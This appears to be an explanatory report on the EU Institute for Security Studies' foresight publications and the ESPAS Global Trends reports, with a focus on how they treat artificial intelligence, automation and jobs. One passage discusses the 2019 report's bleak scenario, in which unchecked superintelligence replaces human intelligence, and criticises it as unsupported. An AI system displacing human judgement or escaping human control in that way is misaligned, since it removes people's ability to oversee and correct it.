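# The EU Institute for Security Studies' foresight work and its scenarios involving artificial intelligence

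## The institute, the ESPAS network and the vocabulary of foresight

The European Union Institute for Security Studies (EUISS) is the EU's think tank on foreign, security and defence policy. It is an EU agency based in Paris, with a liaison office in Brussels and, according to the EU's official profile, a staff of 40. It mostly publishes analysis of current policy, by region or by theme. From 2017 to 2022 it also did foresight work, which is structured thinking about several possible futures to improve decisions in the present. It published five collections of short scenarios under the title "What if...?", and Florence Gaub, its deputy director in the later years of that period, led a report on global trends for the EU institutions in 2019 and wrote an update in 2021. Artificial intelligence is one of many subjects in both the scenarios and the global trends work.

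### The institute

The EUISS opened in Paris in 1990 as the research institute of the Western European Union (WEU), a defence organisation of West European states that existed alongside the EU. In July 2001 the Council of the European Union, where the member states' governments meet, decided to take it over. Agence Europe (2001), a Brussels news service, reported that the institute would start work under the EU on 1 January 2002, stay in Paris and at first use infrastructure supplied by the WEU. This is why some sources date its founding to 2001, the year of the legal act, and others to 2002, when it opened as an EU body.

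The Council of the European Union set out the institute's present legal basis in *Council Decision 2014/75/CFSP* (2014), which replaced the act of 2001. Under the decision, the institute's task is to contribute to EU strategic thinking on foreign and defence policy, and this work should strengthen capacities including analysis, foresight and networking. The mandate therefore included foresight before the first scenario collection appeared.

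The same decision gives governments several forms of control over the institute. The Political and Security Committee, made up of member-state ambassadors, supervises it politically. The EU's High Representative for foreign affairs gives it operational direction and chairs its board, on which every member state has a seat. The board approves the yearly work programme and, by unanimity, the budget, which member states fund in proportion to their national income. The decision also guarantees the institute's intellectual independence, a guarantee it repeats in three places. On paper, then, the analysts reach their own conclusions, although governments have a say in what they study.

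The institute's papers carry a notice about whose views they express. In *What If ... Not?* (Gaub, 2022), the last of the five collections, the notice attributes the views solely to the authors and adds that they are not necessarily those of the EU. Such a notice matters more for scenarios than for ordinary analysis, because readers can mistake a scenario for an official expectation when an EU agency publishes it. The 2022 volume has a chapter by Gustav Lindstrom, then the institute's director, on a British move "from Brexit to Brentry", and another in which the Western Balkans turn away from the EU, though neither scenario was EU policy.

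The institute writes for officials in the EU institutions and national governments, but anyone can read its publications, and its events also bring in academics, journalists and civil society groups. EUISS's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) calls the institute a "trusted interface" between officials and diplomats on one side and think tanks and scholars on the other.

### ESPAS and its reports

The trend reports come instead from the European Strategy and Policy Analysis System (ESPAS), an informal network through which EU institutions and bodies do foresight together. *Global Trends to 2040* (Noonan, Drozd and colleagues, 2024) lists nine members: the European Parliament, the General Secretariat of the Council, the European Commission, the European External Action Service (the EU's diplomatic service), the European Economic and Social Committee, the Committee of the Regions, the Court of Auditors,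 the European Investment Bank and the EUISS.

According to ESPAS's own history, the Parliament launched the network as a pilot project with four participating organisations in 2010, and in 2011 it approved a second stage that was to produce a permanent system by 2014. Senior officials from the member organisations now form a steering group, and the Parliament provides the secretariat.

The network's main product is the Global Trends Report. ESPAS says the report is published every five years, ahead of the European elections, so that the next leaders of the institutions have it when they take office. ESPAS counts four reports, from 2012, 2015, 2019 and 2024, but only the last two fit that schedule. The first came from the pilot project, and the second appeared in March 2015, ten months after the May 2014 elections. The next is due in early 2029.

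Between reports, the network publishes foresight papers and the results of its horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of developments that may become important. The September 2026 issue covers "The Weaponisation of Visual Data" and "Copyright Self". The network also holds an annual conference, which in November 2026 dealt with European security up to 2040.

The EUISS's contribution to the four reports has varied a great deal. The first three reports are easy to confuse because their titles all contain "Global Trends" and "2030", and they can be distinguished only by their subtitles.

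The institute itself produced *Global trends 2030* (2012), edited by Álvaro de Vasconcelos, who then directed both the institute and the ESPAS project. ESPAS's *Pilot Project*, an annex to a later draft report, records that the ESPAS task force commissioned the EUISS to assess the long-term setting in which the EU would have to act. *Global trends 2030* focused on citizens and their expectations, whereas such studies more often start from relations between states.

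Three years later the institute had a smaller role. ESPAS's *Global Trends to 2030* (2015) lists no author in its opening pages, and the Commission, the Parliament, the Council's secretariat and the diplomatic service were responsible for the text. The report draws on four earlier studies, including the institute's 2012 report. The other three, all from 2013, came from outside think tanks: CEPS on the economy, RAND Europe on society, and FRIDE with Chatham House on governance and power.

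*Global Trends to 2030* (2019) is the ESPAS report closest to an EUISS text. It names Gaub as its lead author. Eamonn Noonan, writing for the Parliament's research service when the report came out, said that Gaub wrote it with input from the service's Global Trends Unit and other parts of the network. Neither description establishes how much of any given passage is hers. Gaub also wrote the 2021 update, which ESPAS does not count as a separate report.

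For the 2024 report, the institute was again one of nine members. Noonan and colleagues name a final drafting team of six, including the editor, and thank ten other members of a core team. One of those ten is Naďa Kovalčíková, an EUISS analyst who had written the Western Balkans chapter in the 2022 scenario collection. According to the foreword, the text does not represent the views of any participating organisation, so its passages on technology cannot be taken as the EUISS's later opinion on AI.

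### Forecast, trend, scenario

A forecast states what will happen, preferably with a number and a date so that it can be checked. For example, Noonan (2024), in *Choosing Europe's future*, his summary of the fourth report, forecasts that the EU's working-age population will shrink by 17 million between 2023 and 2040.

A trend is a development already under way that looks likely to continue for some time, such as the ageing of Europe's population. ESPAS warned in 2015 that trends may change direction, lose their relevance or even reverse.

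A scenario describes one possible future and the events that lead to it. Its author does not claim that this future will happen and may not even think it likely.

Foresight can draw on forecasts and trends, but its purpose is to help people make decisions after thinking about several futures. ESPAS has a motto for this: "Foresight is much more about shaping the future than predicting it." The documents do not always use these terms strictly. The 2015 report, for example, defends foresight exercises for "providing predictions of what could happen", which are really scenarios.

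Scenarios come in two kinds. An exploratory scenario starts from the present and describes what could happen, welcome or not. Daniel Fiott's chapter in the 2022 collection, for example, opens in 2027 with a reporter telling the European Commission that the "Med is Dead". In the scenario, the sea has grown warmer and saltier, the EU has set targets for cleaner ship fuel but done too little about fishing practices, and an oil spill off Libya in 2026 has made things worse. Tourist numbers in the region have halved, from 360 million in 2017 to 180 million. Fiott was exploring what would follow if the EU's assumptions about its Mediterranean policies turned out to be wrong, rather than making a forecast.

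A normative scenario starts from a future that its authors want and works back to the decisions that would lead there. On the same subject, it might start with recovered fish stocks and a thriving coast in 2027, then identify the fishing quotas that ministers would have had to agree on, and when. As Gaub describes the series, the 2020 collection took this approach, with scenarios about the desirable results of policy. The other four collections are closer to the exploratory kind.

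Forecasts and scenarios have to be judged differently in hindsight. A forecast fails if its number is wrong. An exploratory scenario does not fail merely because the event it describes never happens, and a normative scenario makes no claim about what will happen. Both kinds of scenario can still fail in their reasoning, if the causes they describe would not produce the effects.

### The publications in order

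The EUISS collections and the ESPAS reports, with the focus of each collection as Gaub summed it up in 2022, are these:

- **2012:** ESPAS, *Global Trends 2030: Citizens in an Interconnected and Polycentric World*, by the EUISS.
- **2015:** ESPAS, *Global Trends to 2030: Can the EU meet the challenges ahead?*, with the EUISS as a source.
- **2017:** first "What if...?" collection, on surprising and disruptive events.
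- **2019:** second collection, again on surprising and disruptive events.
- **April 2019:** ESPAS, *Global Trends to 2030: Challenges and Choices for Europe*, with Gaub as lead author.
- **2020:** third collection, on the results that good policy could bring.
- **2021:** fourth collection, on the cost of not acting in a given policy field.
- **2021:** Gaub's update of the 2019 trend report.
- **January 2022:** fifth collection, on the cost of mistaken assumptions.
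- **April 2024:** ESPAS, *Global Trends to 2040: Choosing Europe's future*, with the EUISS as one of nine members.

Two other EU series are easy to confuse with these. The European Parliament's research service publishes short notes, also titled "What if...?", which have no connection with the EUISS collections. Each note discusses a technology and its possible consequences for the work of the Parliament's members. The European Commission began publishing annual Strategic Foresight Reports in 2020. These are official documents that set out the Commission's own priorities, whereas an EUISS paper carries a disclaimer and does not set out those priorities.

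### Foresight at the institute in 2025 and 2026

Gaub called the 2022 volume the last edition of the series, and the institute's recent output has moved away from foresight. The annual report for 2024 highlights three large studies (on Türkiye, on contestation in world politics, and on ideas for the new EU leadership), together with 22 Briefs and 27 commentaries. It groups the year's events under headings such as energy, cyber and economic security, with no heading for foresight. A Brief of March 2024 by Jan Joel Andersson, a senior analyst, still used scenarios, setting out three alternative futures for EU military missions. But more recent Briefs are policy analysis on subjects such as EU–NATO cooperation, critical minerals and the Sahel.

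No one at the institute appears to hold a foresight post. In July 2026, EUISS's *Analyst Team* listed thirteen people, including Alice Ekman, the research director. The other twelve have portfolios ranging from the Indo-Pacific to the Western Balkans, but none covers foresight. "Strategic Foresight" remains a topic heading on the website. Questions about AI would presumably fall to Joris Teer, who covers economic security and technology, or Clotilde Bômont, who covers cyber and digital technologies.

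The nearest thing to a regular foresight product is now the Global Risks to the EU survey, which the Robert Schuman Centre at the European University Institute launched with the participation of the EUISS's network of experts and two academic networks. According to an announcement carried by the EU news service IEU Monitoring (2025), close to 400 experts took part in the first round at the end of 2024, rating 30 predefined risks by likelihood and expected impact. The stated aim was to generate strategic foresight for EU foreign policy. In the second round, dated January 2026 on the EUISS's *Publications* page, a hybrid attack on EU critical infrastructure ranked at the top, alongside threats from Russia and an American withdrawal of security guarantees.

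A survey of this kind shows which dangers specialists rank highest at a given moment, and repeating it every year can show how their worries shift. However, it can only rank the dangers the organisers put on the list, and unlike a scenario, it does not describe how one event would lead to the next.

Some of the EUISS's scenario work now takes place in closed meetings. In November 2025 the institute hosted delegates from the Council's working group on Asia in Paris and led them through scenario-based exercises on Europe's engagement with the region.

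## Building a "What if...?" scenario, and where AI appears in the collections

A "What if...?" chapter is usually four to six pages of fiction with statistics and footnotes. The analyst picks one development, invents the officials and meetings around it, and uses real figures and place names where the story allows. Each edition gave its authors a different kind of question, and that question largely determines what readers can learn from the stories and how the stories can mislead them.

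### Five editions, five designs

*What if ... Conceivable crises* (Gaub, 2017) presents "grey swans", events that seem unlikely now but could happen. In the introduction, Fiott and Gaub place them between white swans, such as an earthquake in a seismic zone, and black swans, such as an alien attack. Each scenario had to affect European security and leave room for prevention or crisis management, which ruled out nuclear war. It also needed enough data to make a convincing case. Events had to fall between 2018 and 2025, because a period of about five years matches the terms of politicians and most senior officials.

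The stories run backwards, a method the editors call back-casting. Fiott's chapter on Ukraine opens in the summer of 2020, when Russian troops take control of three regions in the south and east under cover of an aid operation. Russia then closes the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, and millions of people lose electricity. Fiott returns to 2018 only at the end, when a hot summer followed by heavy rain bursts a dam on the Dnieper. Kyiv appeals for international help, and Russia offers it. This order prompts the reader to look for the moment when someone could have stopped the crisis, such as the underfunded work to secure the dam. Fiott and Gaub offer no answers of their own. They cast the analysts as the "red team", which probes an organisation's weak points, and the officials reading the report as the "blue team", which has to respond.

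Readers of such a specific story may prepare for its details. Russia did invade southern Ukraine in February 2022, but without a flood or an aid convoy. The chapter would have been much more useful to officials who had used it to think about how the EU would respond to a Russian seizure of the south than to those who had read it as a warning about humanitarian aid.

The 2019 edition kept the surprises but added horizon scanning. According to the EUISS, all 12 scenarios extrapolate from ongoing and recent developments to events in 2021. In *Stress tests*, a brief on crisis exercises, Fiott (2019) recalls plots that include a second Arab Spring, the hijacking of a foreign submarine on EU territory and a clash between Russia and Turkey in the Caucasus. Scanning gives a scenario a firmer starting point, but an author with only two years to cover will tend to stay close to what is already in the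 news.

EUISS's *What If... ?* (2020) turns from dangers to hopes, with 14 futures for 2024 that it calls "White Reindeers" to set them apart from the grey swans. In one, the Middle East and North Africa switch to solar power, and in another Burkina Faso defeats violent extremism. Each comes with a path to the result and concrete recommendations, so an official can argue about a particular step instead of just sharing a worry. The weakness is wishful thinking, because a writer who has already settled on a happy ending has little reason to dwell on the people who would try to prevent it, such as Burkina Faso's armed groups.

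The 2021 volume dealt with the consequences of inaction in 12 scenarios, including *What if… the EU failed to prepare for atrocities in its neighbourhood?* (Mustasilta, 2021). The EUISS presents the collection as an application of the precautionary principle to foreign policy, which means working out the consequences of acting and of not acting before a decision is needed. This is useful because governments often drift into inaction without deciding on it. However, a scenario about the harm caused by inaction can make action seem to have no drawbacks. A fair comparison needs another scenario in which the EU acts and has to live with the results. The 2019 ESPAS report did at least present both action and inaction.

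The last edition, in 2022, turned to mistaken assumptions. Its 11 chapters cover policies that officials expect to work, events they expect to happen and events they do not expect. The opening chapters are about EU policies failing, which was a bold choice for the series. In his foreword to the 2017 volume, Antonio Missiroli, then the institute's director, wrote that the scenarios never explicitly questioned specific EU policies.

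### The assumptions check and the 2022 template

Gaub defines an assumption as a belief that does not rest on evidence, facts or proof. People rarely notice that they hold one, because most thinking is quick and automatic. She is mainly concerned with what psychologists call normalcy bias, the habit of taking for granted that the future will be much like yesterday and today. Her remedy is the assumptions check, which she illustrates with summers in Normandy:

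1. **State the belief.** Summers in Normandy are always cool.
2. **Compare it with reality.** In practice, "cool" means 17 °C.
3. **Set an indicator.** If the temperature rises above 20 °C two summers in a row, it is time to review the belief.

The indicator can only give a warning if someone keeps checking the temperature. Choosing the indicator also takes judgement. Waiting for two hot summers prevents a single freak year from triggering the warning, but it also delays the warning by a year. If summers warmed slowly to 19 °C and stayed there, the warning would never come, even though the original belief would have become rather doubtful.

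The chapters of the 2022 volume follow a common template:

- **"2027"** is a scene, often with dialogue, in which officials discover that a belief was wrong.
- **"2022-2027"** goes back to explain how the belief shaped policy and what followed.
- **"Post-2027"** describes the aftermath, including what the EU does to repair the damage.
- **The timeline** reduces the story to a flawed assumption, the policy based on it and the consequences.

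The template leaves out the last step of Gaub's own check, the indicator. She writes that the scenarios state assumptions, test them and show the consequences if they prove untrue. These consequences replace the indicator, and the timeline has no line for one, so readers learn which assumptions to worry about without being given a number to monitor.

Testing a belief against reality in fiction is also a problem, because the author decides the result. Viola Fee Dreikhausen's chapter challenges the belief that military interventions in civil wars always end as they did in Afghanistan. In her story, China sends 80,000 troops to South Sudan with the narrow aim of stopping an emergency, keeps 25,000 there for three years and leaves behind a peaceful transition. Meanwhile Libya, where Europe has kept its distance, is close to another civil war. The story raises the question of whether Europeans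 have drawn too broad a lesson from Afghanistan, but an invented success in South Sudan is not evidence that real interventions succeed. A reader would need actual cases in which a limited mission worked.

### A full example: when deterrence fails in cyberspace

Patryk Pawlak's chapter in Gaub's 2022 volume is the one closest to digital technology. It is about cyber deterrence, the policy of discouraging attacks on computer networks by building up defences and punishing attackers.

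In the scene for 2027, Daniela Dias, the fictional head of the US State Department, admits in the UN Security Council that the United States attacked the wrong country. The US had blamed Venezuela for a cyberattack on the American food sector and struck back in self-defence, injuring 120 people and wrecking much of Venezuela's oil infrastructure. A domestic terrorist organisation had misled American intelligence. Dias says that alliances and cyber defences have failed to deter attackers, and she promises to prioritise disarmament.

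Pawlak then traces the steps that led there:

- **February 2022:** An EU exercise exposes a split between member states. "Hawks" want tools to punish attackers, "doves" want the EU to prevent conflicts, and "owls" want to hold states to account for what they fail to do.
- **May 2022:** France proposes the owls' approach under the name "cyber compellence". Governments drop it after attacks on critical infrastructure in Ukraine, which a group of countries attributes to Russia.
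- **June 2023:** EU foreign ministers commit themselves to deterrence, following the American argument that those who break the rules must face consequences.
- **After 2023:** China and Russia use the new policy to accuse the West of militarising cyberspace. UN talks on responsible state behaviour end without a consensus report.
- **November 2025:** "Operation Hunger Games" disrupts American food supply chains and causes shortages, higher prices and unrest.
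- **May 2026:** The United States strikes Venezuela, partly to show future attackers what it can do. Nineteen EU member states refuse to support the operation.

The dates are inconsistent, because the attacks that end the French proposal come in "early 2022", before France presents it in May. The error does little harm to the argument, but it shows how easily readers can miss events that are out of order when a story reads smoothly.

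In the aftermath, the advice to the EU comes through a French foreign minister called Dominique Timon. She wants the EU to strengthen resilience, so that attacks do less damage, and to press every state to show what it is doing to comply with international law, because governments can more easily establish that a state has failed to act than prove who launched an attack. She also considers requiring states to report weaknesses in their systems, so that nobody can turn these into weapons, and creating an international agency for attribution and disarmament. By November 2029 she is two weeks away from giving her Nobel Peace Prize lecture.

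The timeline at the end of the chapter lists three flawed assumptions: that deterrence works, that an attacker can anticipate the effects of a cyberattack, and that attribution (finding out who was responsible) gives certain answers. The story combines these assumptions, but each can fail without the others. The disaster in Venezuela follows mainly from a wrong attribution. A government that believed in deterrence but demanded stronger proof before striking back could have avoided it. It also isn't obvious that compellence would have helped, because pressure on foreign governments does little to stop a terrorist group at home. The advice on resilience is better supported, because resilience limits the damage whoever the attacker is.

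The chapter also offers little factual evidence on its main point. A chart shows American indictments and sanctions in response to cyber operations from 2014 to January 2022, against targets linked to North Korea, Russia, China, Iran and Syria. It shows how often Washington punished people and organisations. To judge whether the punishments deterred anyone, a reader would need to know how the number and severity of attacks changed, and whether they would have been worse without the sanctions. A useful indicator, of the kind Gaub recommends, might be a rise in serious attacks for two consecutive years by states already under sanctions.

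### Where AI appears

AI has no part in Pawlak's plot. People plan the attacks, misread the evidence and order the response, and the chapter never mentions AI. This is typical of the series. The 2017, 2020 and 2022 collections have 36 chapters between them, and none has AI, automation or autonomous weapons in its title. Four titles concern digital technology:

- **2017:** North Korea "invades" South Korea in cyberspace (Pawlak).
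- **2020:** The EU launches its first civilian cyber mission (Pawlak).
- **2020:** Europe creates an international platform for social media and news (Nathalie van Raemdonck).
- **2022:** Deterrence in cyberspace fails (Pawlak).

One analyst wrote three of the four chapters, so the digital side of the series depended heavily on that analyst's field. The exception, van Raemdonck's chapter, comes closest to the subject of digital power. It describes a platform that Europe creates for an international audience and, because it belongs to the 2020 edition, treats the platform as a goal rather than a threat.

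Technology plays a supporting part in three other scenarios, and no machine's decision drives their plots. In Fiott's Ukraine story, Russian disinformation blames Ukrainian nationalists for the burst dam and, together with Russian missile defences in Crimea, discourages Kyiv from retaliating. In his 2022 chapter on the Mediterranean, drones that once measured ships' emissions are now used to spot pirates. In Yana Popkostova's chapter on climate neutrality, from the same volume, digitalisation matters because it increases demand for mined metals.

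The institute's summaries of the other two editions do not point to AI either. The 2019 summary mentions conflicts, disruptive political developments and crises. The 2021 summary lists areas including cyberspace, Russia, Africa and the environment.

"Conflicts to come", which Gaub also edited, would seem a more natural place for autonomous weapons, but neither the EUISS nor HCSS, a think tank in The Hague, mentions AI in describing it. The book came out on 18 December 2020, outside the "What if...?" series, and contains 15 fictional scenarios that look ahead to 2030. The EUISS says on its *War and conflict* page that the book is meant to add to, and sometimes challenge, assumptions about how conflicts start and unfold. According to HCSS, whose analyst Lotje Boswinkel wrote one of the chapters, the scenarios draw on technological developments, environmental change and shifts in power. In Boswinkel's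 story, China's Belt and Road Initiative, its programme of infrastructure investment abroad, could drag the country into a war in the Middle East. Other chapters cover environmental terrorism, in Mustasilta (2020), *Green terror?*, mercenaries, in Saari's *Chickens coming home to roost*, and cultural heritage and climate change, in a chapter by Tobias Pietz of ZIF, a German organisation.

The 2017 selection rules required data, which may partly explain this. Analysts could then count past terrorist attacks or armed interventions, but there was almost no record of security crises caused by AI. A rule that keeps scenarios plausible also tends to exclude new technologies until they have caused trouble. The institute did cover AI in its ordinary analysis. "Digital divide?", an EUISS brief, examined what the US Defense Department's 2019 AI strategy meant for Europe and for transatlantic defence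 cooperation. Gaub discussed AI at more length in her trend reports for ESPAS.

### The case for and against a single story

The "What if...?" chapters generally present one future each and do not say how likely it is. Fiott and Gaub chose this format deliberately in 2017. Earlier EUISS studies had presented several futures together, as in a 2015 report with three scenarios for the Arab world in 2025. The editors argued that officials given several futures will debate which is more likely, whereas officials given only one have to deal with the crisis it describes. They wanted readers to ask whether the EU would be prepared, not whether the event could really happen.

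That approach suits a meeting, but it is a poor way to set priorities because a ministry with a limited budget needs some idea whether a danger has a one in ten or a one in a thousand chance of happening. Estimating those odds is a job for forecasting, which, as Brozus (2021) argues in *(Not) Lost in Foresight*, mainly serves governments because they have to act on short-term assessments.

Each added detail can make a story feel more real, but it also makes the whole sequence less probable, because every part has to come true. Pawlak's plot needs at least five things to happen: the EU adopts deterrence, someone attacks the American food supply, Washington blames the wrong country, it strikes back, and the damage is bad enough to divide its allies. If each had an even chance once the previous one had happened, the full chain would have a probability of one in 32, or about 3%. The numbers are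 only an illustration, but the arithmetic applies to any story with many steps.

A memorable story can also lead readers to neglect other possible futures. Bressan and Rotmann (2019) treat scenarios as a way of preparing for a range of futures, and a single story covers only one of them. After reading about Venezuela, an official may worry about false attribution and forget the opposite case, in which the evidence is sound but allies still refuse to act. Fiott and Gaub themselves wrote in 2017 that one should think about a spectrum of futures. A set of 11 stories on 11 different subjects does not provide this, since each subject gets only one future.

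The institute replies that its scenarios exist to prompt decisions. In 2019, the EUISS wrote that foresight is about "choice, decision and action". On this view, a very unlikely story can still be worth reading if it exposes a gap that would matter in many other crises. Fiott therefore advises planners to decide what they want to test before they invent anything. His example is "Virus Z", an unknown disease that appears near a plane crash site in a fictional European country. He chose it because a disease that crosses borders tests response times, cooperation between institutions and equipment stocks all at once. He published it in September 2019, a few months before Covid-19, but the exercise would have been just as useful if no pandemic had followed.

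Some evidence suggests that the method gets officials talking. Before the first collection came out, the EUISS held two workshops with staff from the Commission, the Council's secretariat and the diplomatic service. According to Fiott and Gaub, the scenarios started a debate about budgets, chains of command and who was responsible for what. Fiott said in an interview for DW's *Gray swan scenarios challenge EU crisis response* (2017) that the scenarios were "designed to shock the reader", and that many of the officials had exchanged business cards in the hope of taking the work further. He added that scenarios have limited effect if policymakers then fail to build the capabilities they need. This is the organisers' own account, and it doesn't describe any changes in policy.

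Fiott and Gaub's answer to complaints about bias is less convincing. They suggest that a reader who uses bias to discredit a scenario may reveal more about himself than about its author. Sometimes that will be true, but the same answer would also excuse a badly reasoned scenario. Fiott takes the critics more seriously in 2019. He reports their objections that exercises can be merely symbolic, that they can help an organisation avoid its real problems, and that actual crises rarely follow an orderly plan. He also asks for every crisis scenario to be based on informed forecasts.

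His best example supports combining methods. In the 1970s the oil company Shell studied several possible developments in the Middle East and estimated that oil would rise from $2 to $10 a barrel by 1975. The actual price that year was $13. Shell wrote its crisis scenarios, single stories about what it would do, only after studying this range of futures, and it built up its stocks in time to soften the shock of 1973. In its "What if" podcast, the EUISS lists "how likely is it?" as the last question to ask about a scenario.

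## How the Global Trends reports turned AI into choices for the EU

The ESPAS trend reports deal with AI directly, unlike the "What if...?" collections, and raise questions about what the EU should fund, regulate or refuse. In 2019, AI was one technology among several in this work, and the loss of human control was mentioned in a single unsupported line. By 2025, AI was the subject of a separate paper and the loss of human control was a named risk.

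### AI in the three layers of the 2019 report

Gaub sorts developments by how much people can still change them. Mega-trends, such as climate change and ageing, are already under way and nearly impossible to alter within ten years. Catalysts move faster, over six months to five years, and speed up or slow down other trends. Game-changers depend on decisions people have not yet made, so she phrases them as questions.

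Technology is a catalyst because it moves fast. In that chapter Gaub writes that "machine intelligence is beginning to rival human intelligence". She expects this within a few years because of progress in AI, advanced robotics, connected devices, wearables and 3D printing. She does not say which tasks machines were catching up on, or how anyone had measured it.

She expects a much less dramatic effect on jobs. Machines will take over repetitive and mechanical work, with drivers, mail sorters and telephone operators among the hardest hit, but the change will be incremental and not "sudden or brutal". This fits the sentence about rivalling human intelligence only if machines catch up at particular tasks, because machines that matched people in general would take over other kinds of work too.

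The sources for the jobs passage are uneven. Gaub cites a 2015 World Economic Forum report for her point about incremental change, and she also took her chart of dates for new technologies from it. She attributes the claim that most jobs of the future do not exist yet to "some studies", but the endnote cites a news article about a forecast by the computer company Dell.

Gaub treats technology as a game-changer and frames it as the question "How do we manage new technologies?" She first notes that Europe is in a weak position because China and the United States lead in research and patents. She then asks whether Europeans want to shape digital ethics, and whether they are willing to "invest, de-regulate, anticipate, and legislate". She also asks whether to retrain people before they lose their jobs to automation, and whether to counter technologies that undermine democracy and human rights.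 She writes that if Europe does not respond, others will.

Few officials would answer no to any of these questions, but the answers can conflict. For example, a government may want lighter rules to attract investment and stricter rules to protect rights. Gaub mentions deregulating and legislating in the same sentence without discussing which should take priority.

Autonomous weapons rank low in the chapter on war. Gaub writes that future conflicts might involve drones and "killer robots", but that the real danger comes from attacks Europeans do not immediately recognise, such as infiltration, political manipulation and cyberattacks. Her caution is reasonable, because war forecasters tend to overestimate new technology and underestimate simple weapons. But she treats AI here mainly as military hardware, when software can also help with manipulation and hacking. Her technology chapter does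 mention the use of machines for disinformation.

### Four estimates of automation

Gaub reproduces a 2018 table on "who predicts what" about automation from the European Political Strategy Centre, the Commission's in-house think tank. It compares work by the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, the OECD and the McKinsey Global Institute. A fourth column covers studies of industrial robots by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo and by Bruegel, a Brussels think tank.

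| Study | What it examines | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | 702 occupations | United States | 47% of employment at risk |
| OECD, 2018 | Jobs, including differences between jobs with the same name | OECD countries | 14% of jobs highly automatable |
| McKinsey, 2017 | More than 2,000 activities in 800 occupations | 46 countries | Under 5% of occupations fully automatable, but up to 30% of hours worked by 2030 |
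| Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2017; Bruegel, 2018 | Industrial robots | United States; six EU countries | In Europe, one more robot per thousand workers lowers the employment rate by 0.16 to 0.20 percentage points |

The gap between 47% and 14% comes largely from the unit of analysis. Frey and Osborne gave each occupation a probability of computerisation, which treated everyone with the same job title as facing the same risk. The OECD accounted for differences in what people with the same title do. A bookkeeper who mostly advises clients, for example, would be harder to replace with a machine than one who spends the day entering figures. The studies also cover different countries.

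McKinsey's two figures are compatible. In a group of 100 people who work the same hours, if machines could do all the work of five people and about a quarter of the work of the other 95, they could cover roughly 30% of the total hours. Those 95 people would still have work that machines could not do.

The robot studies measure how machines affect employment rather than the share of work that machines could do. In an area with 100,000 people of working age, a drop of 0.16 to 0.20 percentage points in the employment rate means 160 to 200 fewer people in work. The figure is for Europe, so it presumably comes from Bruegel. Because it covers industrial robots, it gives little idea of what AI software might do to office jobs.

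The other three estimates describe what is technically possible. An employer deciding whether to automate also has to consider wages, the price of the machine and the law. The table goes too far in converting the OECD's 14% into "around 66 million job losses", because a job that a machine could do is not lost until an employer decides to use the machine.

Each estimate would also support a different policy. If 47% of jobs were about to disappear, governments would need to think about incomes for people without work. If machines take over 30% of hours across most jobs, training people within their current jobs matters more. The robot studies would support helping young people, men and workers with a middle level of education, whom the table lists as most affected. Gaub asks whether Europe should retrain workers at risk but does not choose between the estimates, so readers cannot tell how many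 workers are at risk or whom to train first.

### The two scenarios for 2030

The 2019 report ends with one future in which Europe acts and one in which it does not. In the first, AI takes over repetitive jobs, while people keep the main ones and steer AI to support their well-being. Training prepares workers for the disruption. An international agreement like the one the UN Secretary-General proposed keeps people in charge of lethal decisions. The EU also sets up a permanent foresight capacity, which helps its leaders prepare for job losses from automation.

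Gaub writes that without action, robots in war kill indiscriminately, jobs disappear without replacement, big data is used to undermine democracies "and even free will", and the "unchecked evolution of superintelligence replaces human intelligence". She does not define superintelligence, which usually means AI that is more capable than the most brilliant people.

She offers no support for this claim and no endnote, though the weapons agreement in the other scenario has one. The technology chapter suggests otherwise, stating that the loss of jobs to robots does not mean "a world where robots dominate humans". An endnote there cites *Life 3.0*, physicist Max Tegmark's book on the future of advanced AI, but as a source for the chapter's list of occupations at risk.

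To make the claim persuasive, Gaub would have had to explain why superintelligence might arrive by 2030, how it would displace human judgement and what European inaction had to do with it. The last point is the hardest to explain because, in the same scenario, Europe invests little in research and falls behind China, so someone else would probably build the superintelligence. European rules might keep it off the EU market, but it isn't clear how they would stop an American or Chinese developer from building it. The hopeful scenario includes an agreement on autonomous weapons but nothing similar for superintelligence.

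The danger could be real despite the missing evidence, but this scenario describes an outcome without its causes. An official who took the line on superintelligence seriously would not learn from the scenario what to do about it. It therefore falls short of the standard Gaub sets in her introduction, where she writes that good foresight promotes action and that people become less likely to act as the news gets more catastrophic.

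The two scenarios are also too broad to guide AI policy. In the hopeful one, warming stays within 1.5 degrees, Europeans spend 80% of their lives in good health instead of 63%, democracy recovers and people steer AI. In the bleak one, almost everything goes wrong. An official cannot tell from them which decision led to which result, or what to give up when money is short.

Even for AI alone, two scenarios leave out a lot. The EU could invest heavily or lightly, and regulate strictly or loosely. The report shows a Europe that invests heavily and regulates strictly, and one that does neither. It leaves out strict rules with a weak industry and weak rules with a strong industry, the combinations people argue about in debates on European AI policy. Four short scenarios that held climate and health constant would have been more useful.

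Gaub warns that the two futures are extremes and that the real one will most likely lie somewhere in between. This is reasonable for temperature, which can end up between 1.5 and 2 degrees, but there is no obvious midpoint between people steering AI and superintelligence replacing them. The result for AI could also be mixed, with a good agreement on weapons and heavy job losses. The warning stops readers from taking the scenarios as forecasts, but Gaub does not describe the futures she considers more likely.

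### The 2024 report: work, democracy and regulation

Noonan and colleagues dropped the paired scenarios. Each of their trend chapters describes what is happening now, the main uncertainties up to 2040 and what these could mean for the EU. The report ends with strategic questions for the new leadership.

AI is more prominent than in the 2019 report. Noonan and colleagues cite ChatGPT, which reached 100 million monthly users in two months, as a sign of how fast people adopt new technology. They write that generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, "could be the biggest disruptor since the EU was founded", because of its possible effects on education, the economy and the welfare state. They also expect AI to change how states conduct diplomacy and war.

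Noonan and colleagues report that about 40% of workers worldwide, and 60% in advanced economies, have jobs that are highly exposed to AI. This figure is not comparable with the OECD's 14%, because an exposed job is one that AI is likely to affect, whether by helping the person who does it or by replacing them. The OECD found the highest risk in occupations that need little education, whereas Noonan and colleagues write that semi-skilled workers have lost more jobs than people at either end of the skills scale. They also discuss AI as a "digital co-worker", though early research suggests that people find it more motivating and meaningful to work with another person.

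In their chapter on democracy, Noonan and colleagues treat technology as intensifying existing trends. It could make public services more accessible and help governments consult more citizens, but they also point to the misuse of AI and "truth decay", and they leave open whether the benefits or the harms will prevail. Elsewhere they describe virtual worlds that AI could generate for each user, and ask what would hold communities together if people no longer shared one world. This concern is more original than disinformation, but they do not develop it.

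The main question on technology is how EU rules can encourage innovation and economic benefits "while safeguarding against potential harms". Put like this, it asks for everything at once. The supporting questions are better, because a sensible official could answer them either way:

- Should the EU pick winners, or "European champions", in particular sectors?
- How far may the law limit the right to privacy?
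- Who should pay for more research?

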